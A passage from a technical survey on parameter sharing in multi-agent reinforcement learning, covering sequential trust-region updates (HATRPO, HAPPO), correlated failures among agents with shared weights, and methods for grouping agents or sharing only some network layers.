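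Sharing parameters makes the extreme case more likely. If ten agents with the same policy and observation take the same action, their ratios are equal and all move the joint ratio, which is their product, in the same direction. With separate networks, some ratios may rise while others fall. If each is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1/1.2, independently of the others, the joint ratio stays between 0.69 and 1.44 about two-thirds of the time.

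*Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2022) shows that clipping each agent's probability ratio can enforce a joint trust region, including when agents share parameters, but only if the clipping limit accounts for the number of agents. Giving every agent the same limit is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be wasteful because an agent whose teammates barely change could safely take a larger step.

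### Updating in turn: HATRPO and HAPPO

Kuba and colleagues proposed that agents with separate networks update one after another, each taking account of the changes before it. Their two algorithms are heterogeneous-agent versions of TRPO and PPO, called HATRPO and HAPPO. Both rely on a way of dividing the joint advantage among the agents:

$$A(s,a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m(s,a_1,\dots,a_{m-1},a_m).$$

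The term $A_m$ is the extra return the team can expect from agent $m$'s action, given the actions of the agents before it and assuming the later agents follow their old policies. The formula holds for any cooperative game and any order of agents, because each term is the difference between two successive expected returns and the intermediate values cancel when the terms are added.

In the game with rewards 0, 2 and −1, suppose both agents choose action 0 with probability 0.7, so the expected reward is 0.75. If agent 1 chooses action 1, the expected reward rises to 1.1, an advantage of 0.35. If agent 2 then chooses action 0, the reward is 2, an advantage of 0.9; action 1 gives −1, an advantage of −2.1. If agent 2's advantage were calculated without taking agent 1's choice into account, it would be 0.35 for action 1, even though action 1 is the worse response to that choice.

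One round of training has four steps:

1. The team plays with its current policies, and the learner estimates the joint advantage of the actions taken.
2. The learner draws a random order of agents, and the first agent updates its policy within a trust region.
3. For the next agent, the learner multiplies each joint advantage by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the earlier agents' actions. The agent then updates on these weighted advantages.
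4. The remaining agents do the same, and the team collects new data only after all of them have updated.

Suppose agent 1's update lowers its probability of action 0 from 0.7 to 0.5. Plays in which it chose action 0 now get a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and plays in which it chose action 1 get 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. Before the weighting, agent 2 earned 0.6 on average with action 0 and 1.1 with action 1. The weighted averages are 1.0 and 0.5, so agent 2 moves towards action 0, adapting to agent 1's change without any new plays.

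### What the guarantee covers

The exact version of this procedure never lowers the expected return. Kuba and colleagues proved that a new joint policy satisfies

$$J_{\text{new}} \ge J_{\text{old}} + \sum_{m=1}^{n}\big[L_m - C\,D_m\big], \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $L_m$ is the expected advantage of agent $m$'s new policy, given the new policies of the agents before it, and $D_m$ is the largest divergence between agent $m$'s old and new policies across all states. An agent can make its term zero by keeping its old policy, so if each agent chooses the policy that maximises its term, no term is negative and the return cannot fall.

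HATRPO and HAPPO only approximate this procedure. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, $C$ is 39,600, which would allow only tiny changes. HATRPO replaces the penalty with a cap on the average divergence, and HAPPO replaces it with clipping. Both also estimate advantages from samples. The proof assumes that agents observe the full state. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also states this condition for the guarantee.

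Kuba and colleagues also proved that, if every order of updating the agents has a chance of occurring, the policies approach Nash equilibria, where no agent can gain by changing alone. This does not guarantee the best result. In the example game, it is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to choose action 0 with probability 0.6, but this earns 0.8 instead of 2.

### Why exact turn-taking needs separate weights

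If agents share weights, agent 1's update also changes agent 2's policy before agent 2's turn to update. Agent 2 can no longer keep its term at zero by not updating, so the proof fails. Feng, Xing and colleagues (2023) point out in *FP3O* that partial sharing has the same problem, and that successive updates to shared weights can also move the policies too far.

The table gives the probability of action 0 after each update in the example game. Both agents start at 0.7 and use a step size of 0.4. Agents that share weights average their gradients when they update together and use only the acting agent's gradient when they take turns.

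| Weights | Updating together | Updating in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 |
| Separate, agent 1 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Separate, agent 2 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 1 |

Taking turns makes no difference to the shared policy, because agent 2's turn undoes agent 1's update. Agents with separate policies reach a reward of 2 after two turns each. When they update together, they repeat the cycle only because they start at exactly the same point. If one starts at 0.71 instead, they reach a reward of 2 after five joint updates.

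Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) call the practical form of this problem "policy updating baseline drift" in *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning*. HAPPO weights advantages by the ratio of new to old probabilities. If agents 1 and 3 share weights, updating agent 1 also changes agent 3's policy too early, and the learner then calculates a later ratio from the wrong starting point.

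In tests of HAPPO on StarCraft maps, agents that shared networks, either within groups or all together, found cooperative tactics faster at first than agents with separate networks. But under both forms of sharing, win rates swung widely and did not settle at a high level. Storing all the old policies before the first update raised win rates notably, which suggests that incorrect ratios caused part of the trouble. This did not fully solve the problem, because the stored policies still do not reflect how one agent's update changes another.

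### Measured instability

Evidence on whether sharing itself causes oscillation is less clear. Zhong and colleagues found that HAPPO and HATRPO improved steadily on StarCraft maps, while QMIX and MAPPO with shared weights had large oscillations on the 25m and 27m vs 30m maps. QMIX learns action values instead of a separate policy. MAPPO is closer to HAPPO, but its agents differ from HAPPO's in both sharing weights and updating at the same time.

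The oscillations did not always lead to poor results. MAPPO finished with a median win rate of 100% on 25m, compared with 95.0% for HAPPO, and 80.0% on 27m vs 30m, compared with 76.6%. On a simulated humanoid body with 17 agents, however, shared MAPPO failed to learn at all, while HAPPO learned to walk. Zhong and colleagues attribute this failure to the difficulty of controlling such different body parts with one policy, and a complete failure to learn is not evidence of oscillation.

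Le and Ta (2026) got a different result on 27m vs 30m in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*. They gave every agent its own network and found that HAPPO was unstable, while MAPPO did slightly better than even their improved method. HAPPO's guarantee therefore does not ensure steady training in practice, even without shared weights.

They attribute this to HAPPO multiplying each agent's advantage by the ratios of all earlier agents. If ten agents have each made their sampled action 1.2 times as likely, the eleventh receives an advantage 6.2 times as large. The variance of these weighted advantages can grow exponentially with an agent's position in the order. On the 17-agent humanoid, it rose above a million for late agents. Le and Ta cap the product of ratios at 1, which kept the variance near 1 in their tests but biases the estimate.

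Le and Ta also tested shared networks on three StarCraft maps. HAPPO's results varied most on all three, and some runs on MMM2 never converged. The capped version was the most stable. HAPPO with separate networks has the same variance problem, so sharing probably made an existing instability worse. Le and Ta add that large variance does not always harm training and can sometimes help agents explore.

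*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) records oscillation more directly. Despite the title, all agents share one network that estimates action values, and their inputs include agent labels. The agents must reach a common goal on a grid. With 16 agents on a 16 by 16 grid, they quickly learned to arrive at similar times. With 18 agents on a 24 by 24 grid, coordination repeatedly collapsed and recovered during training.

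Yamaguchi tried to separate changing teammates from noisy gradients by measuring the variance of the errors in the network's value predictions, as a sign that teammates were changing, and the variance in the size of the gradients. At low densities of agents, prediction errors varied most, but when agents filled a quarter or more of the grid, gradient variation grew late in training and coordination did not recover. Variance in prediction errors is only an indirect sign of changing teammates, since exploration and rare rewards can also make the errors vary.

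Removing the labels kept both kinds of variation low throughout training, but the coordinated behaviour also disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents drive the instability. However, teammates with an unlabelled shared policy still change as they learn, so the result does not show that their environment became stationary. The experiment also did not compare sharing with separate networks, so it does not show that sharing caused the oscillation.

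### Newer ways to coordinate updates

Sequential updating has become a common response to non-stationarity, and *HCPO* (2025) lists several methods that use it. It can add little training time. In two robot tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that HAPPO took only 8% to 9% longer than MAPPO with shared parameters to train for ten million steps, because collecting experience took up most of the time.

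When every agent reuses the same batch, the joint policy can still be guaranteed to improve, but each agent's individual update is not. *Order Matters* (2023) addresses this weakness and shows that guaranteeing improvement at every agent's turn would also give the team a tighter bound.

FP3O is one of two methods that try to make coordinated updates compatible with parameter sharing. All agents first update in parallel, ignoring one another's changes. A second round of parallel updates, in which each agent takes part exactly once, then accounts for the results of the first. Feng and colleagues proved that the exact procedure improves the joint policy under any type of sharing, but their practical algorithm relies on approximations.

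Yu and colleagues avoid the ratios with OMDPG, a method that uses a critic to estimate how much an agent's action adds when the agents after it respond well. Agents of the same type share a policy network. On MMM2, OMDPG won 89% of battles, slightly fewer than MAPPO's 93%, but on the largest of their new maps it won 65% while MAPPO won 2%. OMDPG also changes the critics and the way agents learn from past experience, so these results do not isolate the effect of removing the ratios.

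*Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses several critics in sequence to update each agent's policy during that agent's turn, from the critic that evaluates the fewest agents to the one that evaluates the most. This avoids averaging conflicting gradients and lets the next agent respond to the most cooperative version of its teammate.

The best order of updates is still uncertain. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on a walking robot with six agents, agents updated in a fixed order learned faster at first but ended with lower returns than those updated in a random order. Le and Ta found little difference between the two. For language-model agents that act one after another, *SeeUPO* (2026) found that updating in random order fails because it breaks the link between the update order and the order in which the agents act. Updating in the order they act, or in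 reverse, keeps that link.

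## Collective error: how one fault reaches every agent

A shared policy can settle without any oscillation and still be wrong. In a collective error, many agents make the same mistake at once because it comes from weights they share. This can happen in three ways:

1. One agent collects misleading data, for example through a broken sensor, and the update changes the weights that all agents use.
2. Agents in similar situations all make the same wrong choice.
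3. The trained network has a weakness, such as an unusual input that it handles badly, and every agent has that weakness.

Bad data are a different problem from gradient interference, which happens when agents need different changes to the shared weights, even if all their data are accurate.

The earlier example of pursuers whose policy has a single weight also shows how bad data spread. Suppose there are now five pursuers, each with a 0.5 probability of going north. All five do so, which is a good move with an advantage of +1, but a fault in the fifth pursuer's reward signal can make it record a different advantage. The table gives the probability of going north after one update with a step size of 1.

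| Advantage the fifth pursuer records | Shared weight, all five | Separate weights, other four | Separate weights, fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (no fault) | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| −1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| −6 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

When the fifth pursuer records −1, the accurate data from the other four outweigh the error, so sharing protects the faulty pursuer from its own data. If it records −6 instead, the error turns all five pursuers away from a good move. Mavroudis and colleagues expect larger pooled batches to make training more stable. This holds for many small errors, but not necessarily for a single very large one.

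### Five agents that each err one time in twenty

Sharing can change how errors are distributed across a team without changing how many there are on average. Suppose each of $n$ agents errs with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, all agents fail with probability $p^n$ and all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. If the errors are identical, these probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$. The table shows these probabilities for $n = 5$ and $p = 0.05$.

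| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability that all five succeed | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Probability that at least three fail | 0.0012 | 0.05 |
| Probability that all five fail | 0.0000003 | 0.05 |

Identical errors make it 160,000 times as likely that every agent fails, but they also make it more likely that every agent succeeds. They are therefore better when five robots carry a beam that falls if any of them lets go. Independent errors are much better when five drones search for a missing person, because only one drone needs to succeed.

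Even errors that only partly overlap can make all the agents fail together. Suppose each of five agents errs in 5% of situations, including 2% that defeat all five, and that they err independently in the remaining situations. All five then fail with probability 0.02, almost entirely because of the common cause, and all succeed with probability 0.84.

Agents that share weights do not always make the same errors. If the shared policy gives the wrong action a probability of 0.05 in every situation and each agent samples its own action, the errors are independent. If the policy instead always chooses wrongly in 5% of situations and all five agents face the same situation, the errors are identical. When the agents face different situations, their errors fall somewhere between independent and identical.

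*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) gives an example in which acting alike helped. Agents with one pretrained network had to report unsafe tasks and stay silent about legitimate ones. None of 48 training runs recovered this behaviour when each agent sampled its own action, but all 48 did when the agents acted on a common random draw, so that either all reported or all stayed silent. With the common draw, agents completed an average of 0.00068% of unsafe tasks, and at least 99.99% of legitimate ones in every run. The common draw also changed the size of the policy gradient and limited exploration to two joint actions, so the experiment does not show which change made the difference.

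### Separate networks can have the same weakness

Agents with separate networks can still make the same errors, because networks that learn the same task can develop similar weaknesses. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) tested this with policies that each controlled a whole simulated robot. The researchers searched for starting states that made one policy unsafe, then tried them on other policies for the same robot. On the four-legged Ant, states that made one policy unsafe also made each of the others unsafe more than 78% of the time. This happened less often on another robot, HalfCheetah.

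If the 78% figure applied to ordinary errors, two separate agents that each err with probability 0.05 would both err with probability 0.039. This is much closer to 0.05, the probability if their errors were identical, than to 0.0025, the probability if their errors were independent. But the researchers deliberately searched for damaging states, so ordinary errors may overlap less.

Studies of policies that play video games also found that weaknesses partly overlap. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), small input changes designed against one policy usually harmed others too, but to a lesser degree, and less still when the other policy came from a different training algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) found that a change computed for a policy in one game lowered the performance of a policy in another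 game by 54.6%, even though the second policy had been trained to resist such changes. Using a different type of network may not be enough protection either. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites evidence that an attack on a policy with memory adapts quickly to one without.

These studies compare single-agent policies, so they do not measure how often agents in a real team fail together. But they suggest that the column for independent errors underestimates how often agents with separate networks would do so.

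### A team that chases the ball

Agents that share a policy can all make the same mistake even when nothing has malfunctioned. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) trained physically identical players in simulated football against scripted opponents. Players that shared one policy often learned to chase the ball together, which left nobody free to receive a pass or guard the goal.

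Teams with a controlled amount of behavioural diversity learned to pass. In five-a-side games, one player also learned to stay near its own goal as a goalkeeper. When players could move but not kick, the diverse team reached an average score of about 1, the maximum, while the team with identical policies reached 0.75.

The researchers then had the best-trained teams of the two kinds play each other 10,000 times. Both teams had scored against the scripted opponents almost every time. The diverse team won 50.6% of the matches, and some of the rest were draws. Bettini and colleagues suggest that diverse players had met a wider range of situations in training, which prepared them for an unfamiliar opponent. But players with no limit on their differences failed to learn the version with kicking and five players a side.

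### Nine hundred agents and one network

Weng and Lee studied a much larger population in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They placed 900 agents on a 30 by 30 grid whose opposite edges join, so each agent has four neighbours. At every step, an agent chooses to cooperate or defect and plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour. Its reward is its average payoff from the four games:

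| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | $-D$ |
| Agent defects | $1+D$ | 0 |

An agent gains $D$ by defecting, whatever its neighbour does. But if everyone defects, everyone earns 0 instead of 1.

All 900 agents use one Q-network, which estimates the value of each action. Its only inputs are the last actions of the agent and its four neighbours, so there are just 32 possible observations. The agents also put their experience into a common store, which has room for the last 100 steps. With estimated values $Q_C$ for cooperating and $Q_D$ for defecting, an agent cooperates with probability

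$$P(\text{cooperate}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q_C-Q_D)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls exploration, and a high temperature makes choices nearly random. It fell over 95,000 training steps, and Weng and Lee measured exploration by its average over the first half of those steps. They then switched learning off, set the temperature to 0.10 and recorded how often agents cooperated over 5,000 more steps. They ran each setting with 30 random seeds.

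Cooperation fell steadily as exploration or $D$ increased. With $D$ fixed at 0.25, the average gap between the two estimated values shrank towards zero as exploration rose. The network settled on a stable policy with little cooperation, and its estimates stayed bounded, so training had not diverged. The decline in cooperation also appeared with 1,600 and 2,500 agents, and with different network sizes, discount factors and optimisers.

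Replacing the grid with a small-world network, which has some long-range links, made cooperation low at every level of exploration. Two other arrangements of neighbours, including a random network with four neighbours per agent, gave almost the same results as the grid.

Weng and Lee conclude that a shared network cannot sustain cooperation when it learns from many agents that are all exploring and changing. To test this, they randomly divided the population into ten groups of 90 and gave each group its own network. Under full sharing, the highest value of $D$ at which cooperation survived kept falling as exploration increased. With separate networks, this value fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered.

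However, the groups cooperated much less to begin with, possibly in part because each group's network received only a tenth as much new experience per step. The researchers therefore counted cooperation as surviving if it stayed above 0.55 under full sharing, but above only 0.15 with groups. A population that cooperated 20% of the time would count as a collapse under full sharing and as a success with groups. The experiment shows that grouping changes how cooperation responds to exploration, but not that it increases cooperation. The researchers made no comparison with 900 separate networks.

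A second intervention kept full sharing but added the current temperature and the progress of training to each observation. Cooperation then stayed stable or rose slightly as exploration increased. Cooperation therefore need not decline under full sharing, and at least part of the problem is that the network lacks information about how far the population has changed. Adding only one signal helped less, and the temperature alone made cooperation worse at high exploration.

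The shrinking value gap is also an incomplete explanation. If the gap were zero, agents would cooperate half the time. If the network had learned only the immediate payoffs, it would value defection 0.25 more than cooperation, and agents would cooperate about 8% of the time. So if agents cooperate far less than half the time, the network must still value defection more highly. The threshold of 0.55 for full sharing is barely above the 0.5 that a network valuing both actions equally would produce.

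The agents may not be making an error. Defection always earns an agent a higher reward in the current round, so it may be what a network trained on individual rewards should learn. Weng and Lee argue that incentives cannot explain everything, because cooperation falls as exploration increases even when payoffs stay the same. But more exploration might also make it easier to learn that defection brings a higher reward. They also report a check in which agents always chose the higher-valued action, but they give its temperature as 1, which in their formula makes choices more random than the usual 0.10.

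No single agent was faulty, and all explored equally, so the study does not show one agent's fault spreading to the rest.

### Faulty observations and actions

A direct test would corrupt one agent's data, sensor or reward during training, once with shared weights and once with separate weights, and measure the effect on its teammates. Several experiments are similar, but each lacks part of this design.

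*Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added noise to observations during training in a task where two robots carry an unevenly loaded rod through a gap. Without noise, both shared and separate networks solved the task. At a noise level of 0.2, separate networks succeeded in more than 80% of episodes and shared networks in fewer than 40%. The noise affected both robots, so the result does not show how a fault in one would affect the other.

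A simpler task in the same paper shows why the shared policy was fragile. Two robots of different mass move along a line, and the team does best if the lighter one moves at full speed and the heavier one stays still. Separate networks can learn these roles without using any observations. Under a shared policy, both robots push at first, the lighter one gains speed faster, and the policy uses the difference in speed to determine which robot should keep going. Noise can make the heavier robot appear faster, and then the wrong robot keeps going. A reliable agent label could make this inference unnecessary, but the experiment did not test sharing with labels.

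Li and colleagues subjected trained policies to 13 kinds of disturbance. Six affected observations, six affected actions and one changed the environment. The observation and action disturbances affected either one agent strongly or all agents more weakly. The researchers measured reward during the disturbance, which they call robustness, and after it ended, which they call resilience. Parameter sharing lowered both on average, and they suggest that a shared policy is more vulnerable when a disturbance affects other agents.

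Li and colleagues' results are weaker evidence for this explanation than they appear. Sharing also lowered reward without any disturbance, and a team that starts with less reward will usually have less during a disturbance too. If reward falls from 100 to 80 with separate networks and from 70 to 56 with a shared network, both lose a fifth, but the shared network gets a lower robustness score. They also combined disturbances to one agent with disturbances to all agents when they assessed sharing. Since they disturbed only trained policies, bad data could not affect the weights.

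Faults can also spread without shared weights. *Attention-based Fault-tolerant Approach for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2019) deals with teams in which some agents' observations have little to do with the true state. Each agent's policy can use the observations of the whole team, so one bad sensor can mislead every agent, even if each has its own network. The paper's method trains agents to select the useful observations.

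The claim that one agent's bad data harm its teammates through shared weights therefore rests mainly on inference. The update formula shows that the data affect the weights every agent uses, but none of these experiments measures how much this harms the teammates.

### Finding and correcting a shared fault

A shared fault also has an advantage, because one repair fixes it for every agent. Suppose a weakness causes a failure once in every 1,000 hours that an agent operates. Five agents with the same network encounter it after 200 hours on average, and a single repair then protects all five. If they have separate networks, each with a different weakness that causes failures at the same rate, the designers need five failures to find all the weaknesses, and the last is found after about 2,280 hours on average. But if one event, such as a sudden fog, triggers the shared weakness in all five agents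 at once, they all fail before anyone can repair it.

A single network is also easier to test. With 1,000 test episodes, a fault that appears in 0.5% of episodes has less than a 1% chance of going undetected. If designers divide those episodes equally among five separate networks, each network gets only 200, and an equally frequent fault in one of them has a 37% chance of going undetected.

Tests need to record which agents fail together. The agents' average success rate can be 95% whether they fail independently or always fail together, so the average does not show the risk of total failure. The choice of disturbances also matters. Li and colleagues found that robustness to a disturbance of all agents does not reliably carry over to a stronger disturbance of one agent.

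Designers can test agents throughout training and return to earlier weights if performance falls, a step called rollback. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied whether further training destroys cooperation that agents have already learned. They continued training policies that had passed a cooperation test, and tested the current weights at fixed intervals with learning switched off. They counted cooperation as lost only after five failed tests in a row.

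If a good policy had a 5% chance of failing each test, independently of the others, it would fail all five tests in a given set with probability 0.0000003. The rule makes false alarms rare, but it lets training continue for four more intervals after the first failure. A designer who can easily restore earlier weights might prefer to act sooner. Hao and colleagues tracked the loss of cooperation but did not test rollback, and they studied sharing between the policy and value parts of a network, not between agents.

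Li and colleagues tested a related safeguard. They kept the version with the best combined score for normal performance, robustness and resilience, rather than the final weights. This raised robustness by 13.62% on average, and the other two scores by less than 3%. If they used the same tests to choose the version and to report its score, some of this gain may be luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Scoring the chosen version on held-out tests, which aren't used in the selection, avoids this bias.

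Another safeguard is to limit how much any one agent can contribute to an update. In the example with five pursuers, an advantage of −6 produces a total gradient of −1. A limit of 0.5 on the total, the kind Weng and Lee used, shortens the step but keeps its direction, so the probability of going north still falls to 0.38. A limit of 0.5 on each pursuer's contribution instead raises the probability to 0.82. However, limiting each agent's contribution would also reduce the influence of an agent that had made a rare and valuable discovery.

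Under full sharing, a rollback discards everything that all agents have learned since the designers saved the earlier weights. With separate networks, designers can restore the faulty agent alone. Sharing within groups is a compromise because, as Christianos and colleagues point out, agents do not interfere with those that use other weights. In their restaurant example, a bad update to the cooks' network would leave the waiters' network unchanged, although the waiters would still have to serve whatever the cooks produced.

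## Sharing within groups and sharing only some layers

Sharing within groups requires deciding which agents belong together. In the robot restaurant, the designer would know each robot's job. If nobody knows the jobs in advance, a program can look for groups in the agents' data. Sharing by layer requires choosing which layers to share.

### Finding groups before training

Christianos and colleagues developed Selective Parameter Sharing (SePS), which groups the agents before they learn a policy:

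1. All agents act at random, and the program stores their observations, actions and rewards.
2. An encoder network receives only an agent's label. It outputs a normal distribution over points in a five-dimensional space, and the program draws a point $z$ from it.
3. A decoder network receives $z$ and the agent's current observation and action, and predicts the next observation and the reward.
4. Once both networks are trained, k-means clustering sorts the agents into $K$ groups according to the centres of their distributions.
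5. Each group gets one policy network, and reinforcement learning begins. The groups stay fixed.

The encoder and decoder minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \beta\, D\big(q(z\mid i)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

where $q(z \mid i)$ is the distribution for agent $i$, and $D$ measures how far it is from a standard normal distribution. The weight $\beta$ is only 0.0001, so accurate prediction matters most.

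The label can reach the decoder only through $z$, so $z$ has to encode whatever distinguishes one agent from another. Suppose a red agent and a blue agent have the same observation and both go left, which earns the red one −2 and the blue one −4. If both have the same $z$, the decoder's best prediction is −3 for each. If they have different values of $z$, it can predict both rewards correctly. Giving two red agents different values of $z$ would not improve any prediction.

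The random play needs far less data than reinforcement learning, and the program can reuse that data to train the policies. The table compares SePS with the two stronger baselines in most tasks. Higher returns are better. In the foraging task, agents of different strengths collect food together, and the best possible score is 1.

| Task | Separate networks | Full sharing with labels | SePS |
|---|---|---|---|
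| Blind-particle Spread, 30 agents, five equal groups | −401 | −547 | −372 |
| Blind-particle Spread, 200 agents, four groups | not feasible | −4,086 | −2,523 |
| Coloured warehouse, 4 robots | 2.93 | 2.42 | 7.03 |
| Coloured warehouse, 8 robots | 0.28 | 10.35 | 20.88 |
| Coloured warehouse, 16 robots | 0.33 | 21.30 | 32.27 |
| Foraging, 12 agents | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 72 | 168 | 179 |

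In Blind-particle Spread, SePS avoided the failure of labelled sharing but only slightly outperformed separate networks. Its largest gains were in the warehouse, where its results also varied less between runs. With 16 robots, the standard deviation was 3.16, compared with 15.13 under labelled sharing.

Both pooling and separation help in the warehouse. Under SePS, robots of one colour learn from one another's rare deliveries, and their network does not have to learn the behaviour required of the other colour.

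The groups matched the agents' true types in every task, although the observations did not include colour. But in the warehouse, robots of different colours also had different possible actions. Robots acting at random rarely deliver anything, so the encoder may have separated them by how they moved rather than by what earned them a reward.

### Too few groups, too many groups

In a warehouse with nine robots and three colours, dividing the robots into fewer than three groups lowered returns, while using more than three made little difference. The earlier calculation about pooled gradients may explain this. Smaller groups have noisier gradient estimates, which more episodes can offset, but merging groups that need different updates adds an error that remains however much data is collected.

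Adding groups must eventually hurt performance. Nine groups for nine robots would give each robot its own network, and robots with separate networks delivered almost nothing in teams of eight and 16. Christianos and colleagues also tested an automatic way to choose $K$, the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within groups with the distance between them. This method reliably produced the groups an expert would choose.

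### Identical agents with different jobs

SePS cannot separate agents that have the same dynamics and rewards but need different roles. The two agents in the XOR game would share one network and could earn at most 0.5. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that repeating the procedure with trained policies might reveal the roles.

*Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (2022) tested SePS independently on StarCraft maps. The table gives the final reward on four of them.

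| Map | Groups found by SePS | Separate networks | Full sharing | SePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s vs 5z | all three together | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| 3s vs 4z | all three together | 9.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4m vs 4z | two pairs | 17.1 | 12.8 | 16.1 |
| 1s1m1h1M vs 5z | each unit alone | 15.3 | 12.3 | 15.3 |

The first two maps have the same three units and differ only in the number of enemies. Full sharing was slightly better on one and much worse on the other, but SePS grouped all three units together on both. The right grouping depends on what the battle requires, which cannot be inferred from random play. On 4m vs 4z, SePS split four identical marines into pairs, perhaps because they start in different places. Christianos and colleagues had seen starting positions affect the encoder on MMM2.

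When designers know the agents' types, they can group agents by type instead of searching for groups. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared GHQ, which groups units by type, with QMIX, which shared one network. With eight marines and three medivacs against 21 marines, GHQ won 66% of battles and QMIX won 30%. On MMM2, both won 85%. GHQ also changes how the groups' values combine, so grouping may not explain the whole gain. The paper's own method won 84% of battles against the 21 marines, using one shared network and different action masks for each type.

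### Regrouping during training

Groups can also change as the agents learn. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MADPS, which compares the agents' policies at regular intervals. It merges part of two agents' weights if their policies are closer than a threshold $\epsilon_1$, and separates part of those weights if the policies are further apart than $\epsilon_2$.

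The distance between agents must not depend on how a programmer numbered the actions. Suppose three agents always choose actions 1, 4 and 5 respectively. The Wasserstein distance computed from these numbers is 3 between the first two agents and 1 between the last two, although actions 4 and 5 may have nothing in common. MADPS therefore trains a network to encode each action distribution together with the observation, and measures distances between the codes. In a test with 15 agents and three colours, distances were below 1.1 between agents of the same colour and above 2.1 between agents of different colours.

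The thresholds must satisfy $\epsilon_2 \ge 2\epsilon_1$. Suppose $\epsilon_1 = 1$, and agent B is at a distance of 0.9 from both A and C. MADPS merges B with each of them, which puts A and C in the same group, although they may be 1.8 apart. If $\epsilon_2$ were 1.5, MADPS would also have to separate them. Longer chains can still cause contradictions, so MADPS controls the order of merging and splitting as well.

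On a harder version of the coloured spread tasks and on four StarCraft maps, MADPS learned better policies than full sharing, separate networks and SePS. Hu and colleagues report that full sharing without labels failed on every spread task because the policy fluctuated between the colours' different goals.

If agents start training with full sharing and no labels, the distances between their policies are all zero, so a rule that splits only agents with distant policies would never split the team. Starting with separate networks avoids this, but the agents then can't learn from pooled data early on, when their policies are worst.

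HetDPS, which Hu and colleagues released in December 2025, uses a broader measure. They distinguish five ways in which agents can differ:

- what they observe
- how the environment changes their state
- how they change the environment
- what earns them a reward
- which policy they follow

HetDPS combines the first four into one distance. As in SePS, a network learns to predict what happens to each agent, but the data come from the current policies instead of random play. A clustering method then chooses the groups and how many there are. HetDPS matches the new groups to the old ones by their overlap, copies weights when a group splits, and combines them when groups merge.

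Data collected under the agents' current policies can reveal roles that do not show up in data from random play. Suppose two agents in the XOR game have separate networks, and one chooses the first action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. That action then gives an average reward of 0.9 to the first agent and 0.1 to the second, so their experiences differ even though the same rules apply to both. If they shared an unlabelled policy, this difference would not arise.

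HetDPS performed best, or about as well as the best method, on four spread tasks and eight StarCraft maps, using the same settings throughout. The distances it measured between agents matched the unit types on hard maps such as MMM2, but often didn't on easier ones. On some maps with only one unit type, the units developed different roles.

The benefit of regrouping is less certain. Hu and colleagues varied the interval between regroupings from 20 to 2,000 updates in the spread tasks and found almost no difference in reward. With 30 agents and five colours, the average stayed between −349 and −351. The colours never change in these tasks, so one correct grouping may be enough. Regrouping also takes time. Relative to full sharing, training ran at 0.99 times the speed with SePS, 0.71 with HetDPS and 0.54 with MADPS. The number of distances between pairs of agents grows with the square of the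 team size, reaching 19,900 for 200 agents.

### A common trunk with separate heads

Agents can also share the early layers of a network, called the trunk, and have their own output layers, called heads. If $\phi$ stands for the trunk's weights and $W_i$ for the weights of agent $i$'s head, the policy is

$$z_i = f_\phi(o_i), \qquad \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i) = \text{softmax}(W_i z_i),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. The two kinds of weights receive different gradients:

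$$\nabla_{W_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[A_i \nabla_{W_i}\log \pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\big], \qquad \nabla_\phi J = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[A_k \nabla_\phi \log \pi_k(a_k\mid o_k)\big].$$

Agent $i$'s experience changes only its own head and the trunk that all agents share. Gradient interference can therefore still occur in the trunk, although the heads can reduce it.

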